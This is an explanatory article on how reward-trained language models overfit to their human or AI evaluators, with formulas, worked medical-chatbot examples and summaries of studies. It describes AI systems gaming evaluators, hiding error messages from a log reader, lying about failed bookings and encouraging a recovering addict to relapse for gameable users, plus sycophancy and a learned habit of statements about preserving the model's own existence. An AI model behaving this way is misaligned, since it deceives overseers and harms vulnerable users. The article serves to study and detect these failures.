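# Overfitting to evaluators in reward-trained AI models, and how to detect it

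## How a model trained on reward depends on its evaluators

Overfitting to evaluators happens when a machine learning model gets better at winning the approval of whoever judged it during training than at the task itself. It mostly concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers finish those systems by training them on judgments of quality. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so someone judges sample answers, and developers turn those judgments into a number, called the reward, and adjust the model to increase it.

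An evaluator is any person or model that supplies such judgments. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward). Evaluators have a blind spot if they regularly accept some kind of error as good work. An answer containing that error then earns as much reward as a correct one, possibly more.

Medical advice is a useful example because most of its readers cannot check it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted to an online forum of doctors. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. The model said the surgery might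 help but was not guaranteed to, which sounds sensible to someone without medical training. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and 44% fell into a low-accuracy group. Members of the public rated answers from that group about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' own. If a company hired people like these to rate its medical chatbot, their ratings would probably reward inaccurate answers about as much as a doctor's answers.

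### From ratings to reward

The usual recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn its GPT-3 model into an assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for a set of some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Training fits the numbers to the raters' choices through this formula:

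probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. In the last step, the policy answers about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm then shifts the policy towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the imitation stage. These prompts have no human labels, so in this step the contractors' opinions affect the policy only through the reward model, which predicts them.

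At the medical company, a rater sees two answers about emphysema and picks one. If most raters pick the gentle "it might help", the reward model learns to predict that choice accurately. The policy then earns reward for gentle answers that are wrong, even though every part of the pipeline has worked as designed.

Paid contractors are only one source of judgments. *Preference Data*, in Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes chat products that ask users to choose between two answers or click a thumb up or down. It also notes that many teams skip human data because of its cost and use feedback from an LLM judge, which is another language model instructed to grade outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy is then trained toward one model's approximation of what people value, and the reward carries over that model's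 blind spots. An automatic checker can sometimes replace human and AI judges for mathematics and code, but rarely for medical advice. Such a checker typically tests only the final result, not how the policy reached it.

An LLM judge's agreement with doctors can also hide disagreement about what is wrong with an answer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on whether medical answers left out critical information. When both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. A policy trained against such a judge learns to fill the omissions the judge flags, which are often not the ones that concerned the clinician.

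### What the score contains

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused. The first is true quality, which is what the developers want. The best available estimate of it is a reference judgment, for instance from several physicians with no time limit. The second is the judgment of the training panel, the evaluators whose opinions were used in training. They usually work quickly and alone. The third is the training score, the number that reinforcement learning actually raises.

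The difference between the first quantity and the last has several sources, so it helps to write the training score as a sum:

T = Q + S + P + M

Q is true quality. S stands for errors that all the evaluators share, P for errors peculiar to this panel, and M for errors of the reward model in predicting the panel. The panel's own judgment is Q + S + P. (If an LLM judge hands out the reward directly there is no separate M, and the judge's mistakes all fall under S and P.)

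In an example with invented numbers, the emphysema answer deserves a 2 on a ten-point scale. Lay raters in general do not know what causes the condition and add 3 points (S = 3). This panel was also told to favour cautious wording, which adds another point (P = 1). Ouyang and colleagues, for example, suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions partly because they had told their labelers to reward humility. Finally, the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, which adds another point (M = 1). The training score is therefore 7.

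A held-out evaluator is one whose judgments were not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. A second group of lay raters, without the instruction about cautious wording, would give the answer a 5. Comparing the two groups' scores reveals the two points that came from P and M, but not the three from S, because both groups make the same mistake and S cancels out of the subtraction. Detecting S requires the physicians' score of 2. The difference between the two lay groups' scores is strictly P + M − P′, where P′ stands for errors peculiar to the second group, so those errors can also produce a difference.

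The boundary between S and P depends on which evaluators are available for comparison. If the held-out group is a second lay panel, both panels are ignorant about collapsed lungs, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the error. The same ignorance is peculiar to the training panel when the held-out group is made up of nurses, and the two groups' scores then differ.

It is hard to say in general how much S distorts lay ratings of medical answers, but there are signs that it does more than add a constant. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave similarly favourable ratings to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Five physicians rated the same answers. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. For Gemini, higher accuracy went with more lay trust. Ten lay raters are very few, and the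 results differ between the two models. Still, if the ChatGPT pattern held for a real panel that rewarded ease of reading, training on the panel's ratings could make answers worse.

Disagreement among annotators is a smaller worry than the bias they share. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each annotator's bias into the average over the annotators and a personal deviation from it. The average depends only on the prompt and the response, so a policy can learn it. No policy can represent the deviation, because it depends on who is rating, which the policy never observes. The paper proves this for a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the reasoning carries over to a reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response. In the notation above, the average bias is S + P. Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the estimate of that average more precise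 but does not remove the bias.

Much of the quantitative research has looked at M alone. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of humans, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and measured how far a policy could raise a small model's score before the large model's score fell. The fall is a sign of overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher measured reward still means better outputs. This design made the experiments affordable, but it treated the large model's labels as correct by definition. The researchers note that a mismatch between labels and what people intend is another source of overoptimization, which their experiments don't cover.

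### Exploitation and difference of taste

The earliest well-known case of a policy fooling its human evaluators comes from the project that brought this style of training to prominence, which OpenAI carried out with DeepMind and described in *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each pair. A model learned the person's goal from these choices, and a simulated robot learned from that model. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a successful grasp to the people watching. The team drew thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

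Here the reward model probably contributed little to the error, since it predicted that people would approve and they did. The error was in S, because anyone looking through that camera would have made it. Ratings from a new group of people would have confirmed the false result, but a second camera would have exposed it.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a different failure from the same project, in an agent learning to play the video game Pong. When human feedback stopped early in training, the reward model sometimes overestimated rewards in situations it had no feedback on. The agent learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win the point. A person rating that clip would very likely have marked it down, so this was error M, and a few new human ratings would have exposed it. Wen and colleagues consider this the less harmful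 kind of exploitation because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. Their own experiments show language models misleading the human raters as well.

Both are cases of evaluator exploitation, in which a policy gains reward for outputs that its human or model evaluators wrongly accept. Two other things can look similar.

A reward model can overfit by fitting noise in its labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, because comparisons from a single ranking overlap heavily. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for each prompt together. A team can catch this kind of overfitting before any policy exists by testing the reward model on comparisons it has not seen. The noise adds to M, and a policy may exploit it later. In the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes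 this from what a policy does afterwards. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimized policy gets better at raising the score, even on new prompts, but the score doesn't quite measure what it should.

The other is taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy, and notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference. A policy that learns to write briefly for people who like brevity is giving them what they want. The sum above treats every difference between the panel and Q as an error, which is only fair if Q already includes what these users legitimately want.

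In practice, a single vote can reflect both an evaluator's taste and their mistakes. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India chose between two chatbots, Verity and Max. On a scale where 0 means Max and 1 means Verity, participants with more education averaged 0.64 and those with less averaged 0.28. Several participants said that a consultation without a prescription had little value. Participants also took short, directive language as a sign of competence. The liking for directive language is mostly taste, but the belief that seeing a doctor must end in a prescription is a medical misjudgment, and a chatbot that learned to satisfy it would do harm. If developers train a chatbot on one group's preferences and test it with the other group, the scores will differ whether the cause is taste or error, so someone has to establish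 separately whether the advice was sound.

The policy doesn't need to intend any of this. Training made the movements that earned approval more frequent, and the robot needed no concept of a camera or of a person behind it. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers, who had followed a standard procedure, did not intend it. Whether a model also acts on beliefs about its grader needs a separate test.

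### The approval gap and the transfer gap

Both gaps measure how much faster one judgment rises than another over training.

The approval gap is the rise in evaluators' approval minus the rise in correctness as measured by the reference judgment. The transfer gap is the rise in the training panel's score minus the rise in held-out evaluators' score on the same outputs and the same scale. In the invented example below, two chatbots start from the same point and train on the same lay panel. The numbers are the percentage of answers that each group accepts.

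| | Before training | Chatbot A after | Chatbot B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training panel | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Held-out lay raters | 58 | 74 | 62 |
| Physicians (reference judgment) | 55 | 57 | 74 |
| **Approval gap** | | **18** | **1** |
| **Transfer gap** | | **4** | **16** |

For chatbot A, the panel's approval rose by 20 points and correctness by 2, so the approval gap is 18. The held-out raters' approval rose by 16, so the transfer gap is only 4. A team that looked only at the transfer gap would miss that both lay groups had come to accept many wrong answers. Chatbot B has a large transfer gap, but its accuracy did improve. The gap is most likely there because B's manner suits one group and puts off the other.

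Rises measure the effect of training better than levels do, because the panel was already 5 points more generous than the physicians before training began. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also measures from the first step, so that a judge's initial errors do not count as hacking. Raw scores from reward models have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores to make the untrained policy average zero before they compared anything.

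An approval gap is not pure exploitation either. The panel's approval rate A mixes two kinds of acceptance:

A = C × t + (1 − C) × f

where C is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the panel accepts, and f the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Clearer writing can raise t, because raters stop rejecting correct answers that they had found confusing. That widens the approval gap and harms nobody. Suppose t stays at 80% for chatbot A. Then f must have risen from 36% to 80%. If instead the writing became so clear that the panel accepted every correct answer, f after training would still be 53%. So the gap calls for a look at the wrong answers on their own.

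Approval gaps occur in real training runs. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems with LLM judges as the only source of reward. The judges' acceptance rate rose, but accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. This is an approval gap, although the small accuracy gains partly reflect the policies' limited ability to improve. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points and the smaller one showed no detectable gain, so the smaller policy's flat accuracy is weak evidence that the judge misdirected its training.

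Scores from two judges can also move in opposite directions. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy trained against a small judge eventually earned very high rewards from it. But a much larger judge, which the researchers treated as their gold standard, scored the policies lower as training went on. These scores fell furthest for policies whose training judge did not reason before grading. The larger judge is also a language model, so any flaw that both judges miss would not show up in the gap between their scores.

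## Why training finds the errors that evaluators accept

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they were good or the evaluators misjudged them. How many misjudged answers it reinforces depends on what the evaluators get wrong, what they can see, and what the policy can infer about the evaluators.

### Picking the best score

The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, which developers use to get better answers without training the model further. A developer samples, for example, 16 answers from the model, a rater scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

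Suppose that the true quality of the answers and the rater's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score is their sum, so it has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so they also contribute equally to this lead. On average, the highest-scoring answer is 1.25 points better than the mean, and the rater has overrated it by 1.25 points.

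Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula:

expected overestimate = (error's share of the score variance) × (standard deviation of the scores) × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

Here that is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77 = 1.25. Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats it, the decline in people's performance after a promotion, and overoptimization in best-of-N sampling as instances of the same selection effect.

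In this example more sampling still helps. With 4 answers instead of 16, the winner's quality is only 0.73 above average, and the overestimate is also 0.73. The score exaggerates a real improvement. Hu and Tang prove a case in which quality falls instead. A system proposes changes to itself and keeps any change that scores better than the current version on a fresh set of test questions. If every proposed change does the same small amount of harm, the system keeps the ones that score better by chance, so it gets steadily worse while each accepted change shows a gain.

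The researchers also tested the theory on Qwen language models. Each model rewrote its own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small selection set of questions. The researchers estimated true accuracy using 600 other questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were improvements. The final score on the selection set exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the theory predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1, although the prediction was off by several points in individual settings. Performance declined in some exploratory runs but not in the preregistered ones.

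The error in those experiments came from having few questions, so adding questions reduced it. But a rater who doesn't know what causes subcutaneous emphysema will not learn it from rating more answers, so collecting more of that rater's ratings will not remove the errors caused by this gap in knowledge.

### From selection to training

Reinforcement learning does gradually what best-of-N sampling does in one step. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this makes a flaw more common. Their subject is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any flaw. In RLHF with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by e^(βr), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reward and β is the strength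 of the optimization. If an answer either has the flaw or lacks it, then

change in the share of flawed answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of flawed answers at the start, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among flawed answers, m₀ is the same average among sound ones, and Z is the average over all answers. The flaw spreads exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose that 10% of a medical chatbot's answers wrongly recommend surgery, and that these answers earn one point more than the rest. Their share rises to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 2, and 86% at β = 4. If the starting model never makes the error, p is zero and the share stays at zero. The spread of an error therefore depends on both how often the model makes it before training and how readily evaluators accept it.

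A flaw can also spread when raters dislike it on average. Suppose every sound answer scores 1, while 95% of flawed answers score 0 and the other 5% are so persuasive that they score 5. Flawed answers then average 0.25. Under weak optimization (β = 0.5), the share of answers with the flaw falls from 10% to 9.5%. Under stronger optimization (β = 1), the persuasive flawed answers become common enough to raise that share to 25%. A team that checked early in training could see the error declining and conclude that the raters were catching it.

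These mathematical results describe an ideal optimum, which real algorithms only approximate. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar, exact result for best-of-N sampling. They also measured reward models on several datasets and found that the models often rewarded agreement more than correction, and that the direction of this difference predicted which way behaviour moved.

### Why more raters may not help

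An obvious remedy for a rater's errors is to hire more raters and average their scores. If five raters make independent errors, averaging cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2. But raters who come from the same background, follow the same instructions and work under the same time limit will make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, the error variance of the average of k raters is

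r + (1 − r)/k

The first term is the error the raters share, which averaging doesn't reduce, and the second is the error specific to each rater, which averaging divides by k. With r = 0.5 and five raters, the error variance falls only to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Adding more raters can never bring it below 0.5, which two independent raters would achieve.

In the best-of-16 example, this changes the result as follows:

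| Raters | Error variance | Quality of the winner | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Five, r = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited number, r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

Of the 0.84 points by which the five similar raters overestimate the winner, 0.70 come from mistakes they share. The winner's true quality is 1.40, but five new raters from the same pool would give it an average score of 2.10, close enough to the original 2.24 that the team could mistake the new score for confirmation.

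The proof in *BA-DPO* implies that shared errors are also the ones a policy can learn. If every rater holds the same mistaken belief, answers that match it earn undeserved reward on thousands of prompts, and all those updates push the policy in the same direction. This is the main danger of a narrow group of raters. The arithmetic is exact under the given assumptions, but r = 0.5 is an invented value. To estimate r for its own raters, a team would need reference judgments of the same answers.

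### What the evaluator cannot see

If all raters read the same incomplete record of what the policy did, their errors can be almost perfectly correlated. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards in that situation.

In their formal setting, the policy's actions produce a sequence of states s. This has a true return G(s), which is the total reward that the human evaluator would give it after seeing everything. The evaluator actually sees only some observations, and forms a belief about which sequences might lie behind them. When comparing two sequences, the evaluator prefers one over the other with the probability given by the same formula that section one used for reward models, applied to the expected return under that belief. A standard RLHF system treats these choices as if they came from someone who had seen everything. It therefore learns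 a different quantity:

G_obs(s) = the average true return of the sequences the evaluator considers possible, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is

The policy that maximizes this is the one whose work looks best. The difference between G_obs and G is an overestimation error if G_obs is higher and an underestimation error if it is lower.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, without referring to intentions. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, which in their main theorem is the policy with the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimation error and also looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimation error but has a lower true return, for example because it spends effort proving that it did its job.

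The theorem applies when a given state always produces the same observation. In that case, if a policy is optimal under RLHF but the truly best policy is not, the RLHF-optimal policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows because the apparent return equals the true return, plus the overestimation error, minus the underestimation error. The RLHF-optimal policy has a lower true return than the best policy but a higher apparent return, so its overestimation error must be higher or its underestimation error must be lower.

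In the simplest example, an AI agent installs software while a person reads the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing the graphics drivers. Installing CUDA, a package that needs those drivers, earns another 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages while installing CUDA, and the person would deduct one more point for a hidden failure. CUDA installs successfully half the time.

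When the log reports the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Someone who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. A log with a visible error is worth −4. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look better even though it is actually worse:

| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
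|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to suspect a hidden failure with a probability above 5/(5 + d), where d is the number of points deducted for hiding one. With a one-point deduction, the threshold is about 83%.

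An evaluator's suspicion can also lead to overjustification, in which the agent takes a worse action to show that it hid nothing. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice, with a true return of 1, but to the evaluator its return appears to be −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging has both a true and an apparent return of −2.5, so RLHF selects an agent that attempts the installation even though it will probably fail.

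When Lang and colleagues trained a policy on this task with a simulated evaluator, its behaviour switched where the formula predicted. They also gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs so that it could correct for them. That helped in other cases, but with the numbers in the table the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm cannot learn how the person values those two outcomes separately, even from unlimited feedback.

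A proof and simulations of very small tasks support the claim that training finds the errors evaluators accept. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and evaluators who weigh possibilities consistently but don't know which policy they are judging. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved would not be fooled on average. There are also real cases, such as OpenAI's robot hand, which fooled people who saw it from only one camera angle. Lay raters of medical advice are in a similar position because they can read the whole answer but don't know, for example, whether a patient's lung has collapsed.

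### Exploiting a few users

A policy trained on ratings from unseen annotators can learn only what works on them on average. In a chat product, however, the user who writes the message may also rate the reply with a thumbs up or down, and the message can reveal a lot about that user.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a policy does with this information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. A second language model took the user's perspective and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The conversations covered four kinds of use, and in all of them the feedback could reward bad behaviour:

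| Environment | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
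| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate examples of good and bad replies and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round they collected conversations with the current model, labelled the top-rated sixteenth as good and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad, and trained the model on both. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking results are another example of the hidden-error problem, in a language model that talks to its user.

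At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. It is hard to believe that everyone seeking help with an addiction would do so, so in the therapy environment the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model saw character notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to everyone else.

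One comparison changed only the character notes about the user, a man three days off methamphetamine who was afraid of losing his job. When the notes described him as dependent on the model's guidance, a model trained with 10% gameable users told him to take a small dose to get through the week. When the notes described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, the same model urged him not to relapse.

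The model could learn to target gullible users without being told who they were. When half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the notes on users' character with hints about their favourite colours, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

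An average over users easily hides harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a policy gives harmful advice in nine out of ten conversations with them and never in other conversations. Only 1.8% of all conversations are then harmful. If the vulnerable group's average rating rises from 4 to 9 while everyone else's stays at 7, the overall average rises from 6.94 to 7.04, which looks like a small improvement. A random panel of 50 users has a 36% chance of including nobody from this group. Testers who pretend to be users will also miss the problem if their messages don't contain the cues that trigger it.

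Standard evaluations also missed it. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests, which measure whether a model changes its quiz answers or its opinion of a text to suit the user, and a toxicity test in which the model completes unfinished sentences. The scores often barely changed, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users in the therapy environment were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

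The researchers tried two fixes. They mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, which had little effect on the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than before. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple question about harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably.

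In the booking task, vetoes stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. The veto model had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception, but it still missed many of the subtler cases. In the therapy and political environments, the veto model removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the trained model still became harmful from training on the borderline ones that remained.

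When the researchers asked the trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The scratchpad text is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

These simulations cannot show how many real users would reward such behaviour, or how clearly their messages would identify them. They also make the result more likely by assuming that the booking tool always fails and that, in the action-advice environment, users who take the harmful step go on to have a good experience. The researchers argue that real feedback only has to resemble the simulation for a small minority of users. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it by repeatedly deploying and retraining such a model on real people, which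 would be expensive and ethically difficult. OpenAI did blame short-term feedback for the sycophancy of its GPT-4o model in 2025, though that behaviour extended well beyond a small group of users.

### Preferences that pass through scores

A policy trained with an LLM judge can also pick up preferences unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a preference for one animal, for instance by telling it "You love elephants". The policy wrote lists of numbers or invented words and was not allowed to use the animals' names. The judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the policy received only those scores. After 80 training steps, the policy's own preference had in many cases moved towards the judge's animal, compared with an otherwise identical run whose judge preferred a different animal.

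The policy picks up the judge's preference through details of the lists that look meaningless. A judge with a preference for elephants gives slightly higher scores to invented words that share letters with "elephant". When the lists contain numbers, the animal in the judge's instructions affects which sizes of number the judge favours. The policy writes eight lists for each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The same weights produce both the lists and the policy's answers about animals, so an update that favours certain lists can also make the policy slightly more likely to say "elephant" when asked for a favourite animal.

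Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of policy model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed a basic check on whether the model could write valid lists. Transfer appeared in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be false. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7% between the paired runs, and the policy's actual answers hardly changed.

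The best evidence that the judge's preference was the cause comes from an experiment in which the researchers scored every list with both judges and trained on the average of the two scores, which removes whatever the judges disagree about. The transfer disappeared in both combinations they tried, although the policy changed as much overall as before.

They repeated the procedure with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive replies. Seven of the twelve combinations showed transfer at some point in training. Six showed it at the end, but in two of those the policy had moved away from the judge's preference. In three combinations, the choices implied by the policy's answer probabilities shifted towards the judge, by at most one percentage point.

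These were real training runs with artificial preferences, so they show that the route exists but give little evidence of how much it matters in practice. The models had only one to two billion parameters. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, and the researchers detected no transfer when they used larger judges or judges from a different model family. The original judge's score was a text probability, whereas a commercial LLM judge would more often give a grade. Still, a company that uses its own model to judge that model's successor could have a version of this problem, and reading the training outputs would not reveal it. In the notation of the first section, the judge's preference belongs to P, the errors specific to the training evaluators.

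### Flaws that come with good answers

Evaluators can also spread a flaw even when they correctly judge which answer is better. In RLHF, raters usually compare the model's own answers, as they did for InstructGPT. Suppose a medical model learned much of what it knows from one hospital's website, so its best-informed answers tend to recommend that hospital. Raters pick those answers because they are accurate, but a preference label doesn't record the reason, so the reward model learns to reward recommending the hospital.

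In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to have this kind of link between quality and an unwanted habit. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the model's replies were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best reply with the worst. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred reply mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. In a survey of human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

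Given pairs of replies with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher reward to the version with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the share of replies containing the word from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%.

The same thing happened under best-of-N sampling with nine other habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike or Tesla, and statements about preserving the model's own existence. The effect did not require the trigger phrase, but it did require a link between habit and quality. The word did not spread when replies with and without it were about equally good, but when replies containing it were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling raised its frequency from 11% to 33%.

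Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. The researchers tried four independent reward models that preferred replies without the word when the content was otherwise similar, but the word still spread because the replies containing it were better. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that what matters is whether flawed answers are overrepresented among high-scoring ones, for whatever reason. The biased data could also do harm by itself. When Hahm and colleagues used it to train reward models for two models that had no link between the word and better replies, the word became more common in both, rising from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

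Existing remedies that reduced the habit also limited how much the answers improved. Two reward models designed to resist such exploitation kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of replies, but the resulting policies beat the original model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the win rate rose above 90%, but the word appeared in every reply. Collecting new comparisons from the trained model and repeating the process suppressed the word by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly. A proposed test for the problem checks whether a model's replies fall into two distinct groups with different rewards, but its false positive rate was 56%.

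Alignment tampering can happen without the model being aware of its training, though the name suggests deliberate corruption. The evidence comes from controlled experiments in which the researchers created the link between habit and quality themselves, and they say it is an open question whether the link arises in ordinary training. They cite earlier findings that hint that it does, such as political bias in reward models trained only to prefer truthful statements.

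## Measuring what the evaluators miss before training starts

Before training, a team can estimate both how often the starting model makes an error and how readily the evaluators accept it. To estimate how readily they accept it, the team has to show the evaluators answers that it already knows are wrong and count how many they accept. Asking the evaluators which errors they miss doesn't help much, because people can't list mistakes they don't notice.

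### Planting errors

At the medical company, a physician would take a set of correct answers, edit some of them to contain one error each, and record the errors. The company would then sort the errors by what a rater needs to know to catch them. Careful reading is enough to catch an answer that recommends bed rest in its first paragraph and daily exercise in its last. To notice that a painkiller dose is too high, a rater has to know the limit or look it up. To reject lung surgery as a treatment for air trapped under the skin, a rater has to know what causes the condition.

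The company puts the edited answers into the raters' normal queue, with the usual instructions, pay and time limit, and no hint that they contain errors. For each type of error, it calculates the panel's false positive rate, which is the share of these answers that the panel accepts. The queue also has to include correct answers, because a panel that rejected everything would have a false positive rate of zero.

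*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) contains a very small example of sorting errors this way. A programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification without knowing that it contained three planted errors. All three raised concerns about a surveillance feature with a hidden opt-out. Only the programmer flagged a flaw that would let attackers send commands to the database. Nobody clearly identified a contradiction between processing data in real time and in batches, though the programmer came close. A larger panel of psychologists would probably have missed the security flaw too.

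Raters also miss errors that take no special knowledge to see. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers paid crowdworkers almost £800 to judge summaries. They screened participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a simple, easy-to-see attention check, but only 24% passed. An audit therefore needs some obvious errors. If raters accept those as often as the difficult ones, the cause is probably inattention or lack of time, and more knowledgeable raters won't fix it.

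The audit also has to be fairly large to measure each type of error separately. If the panel accepts 20 out of 50 planted answers, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. If it accepts none of the 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### What human raters let through

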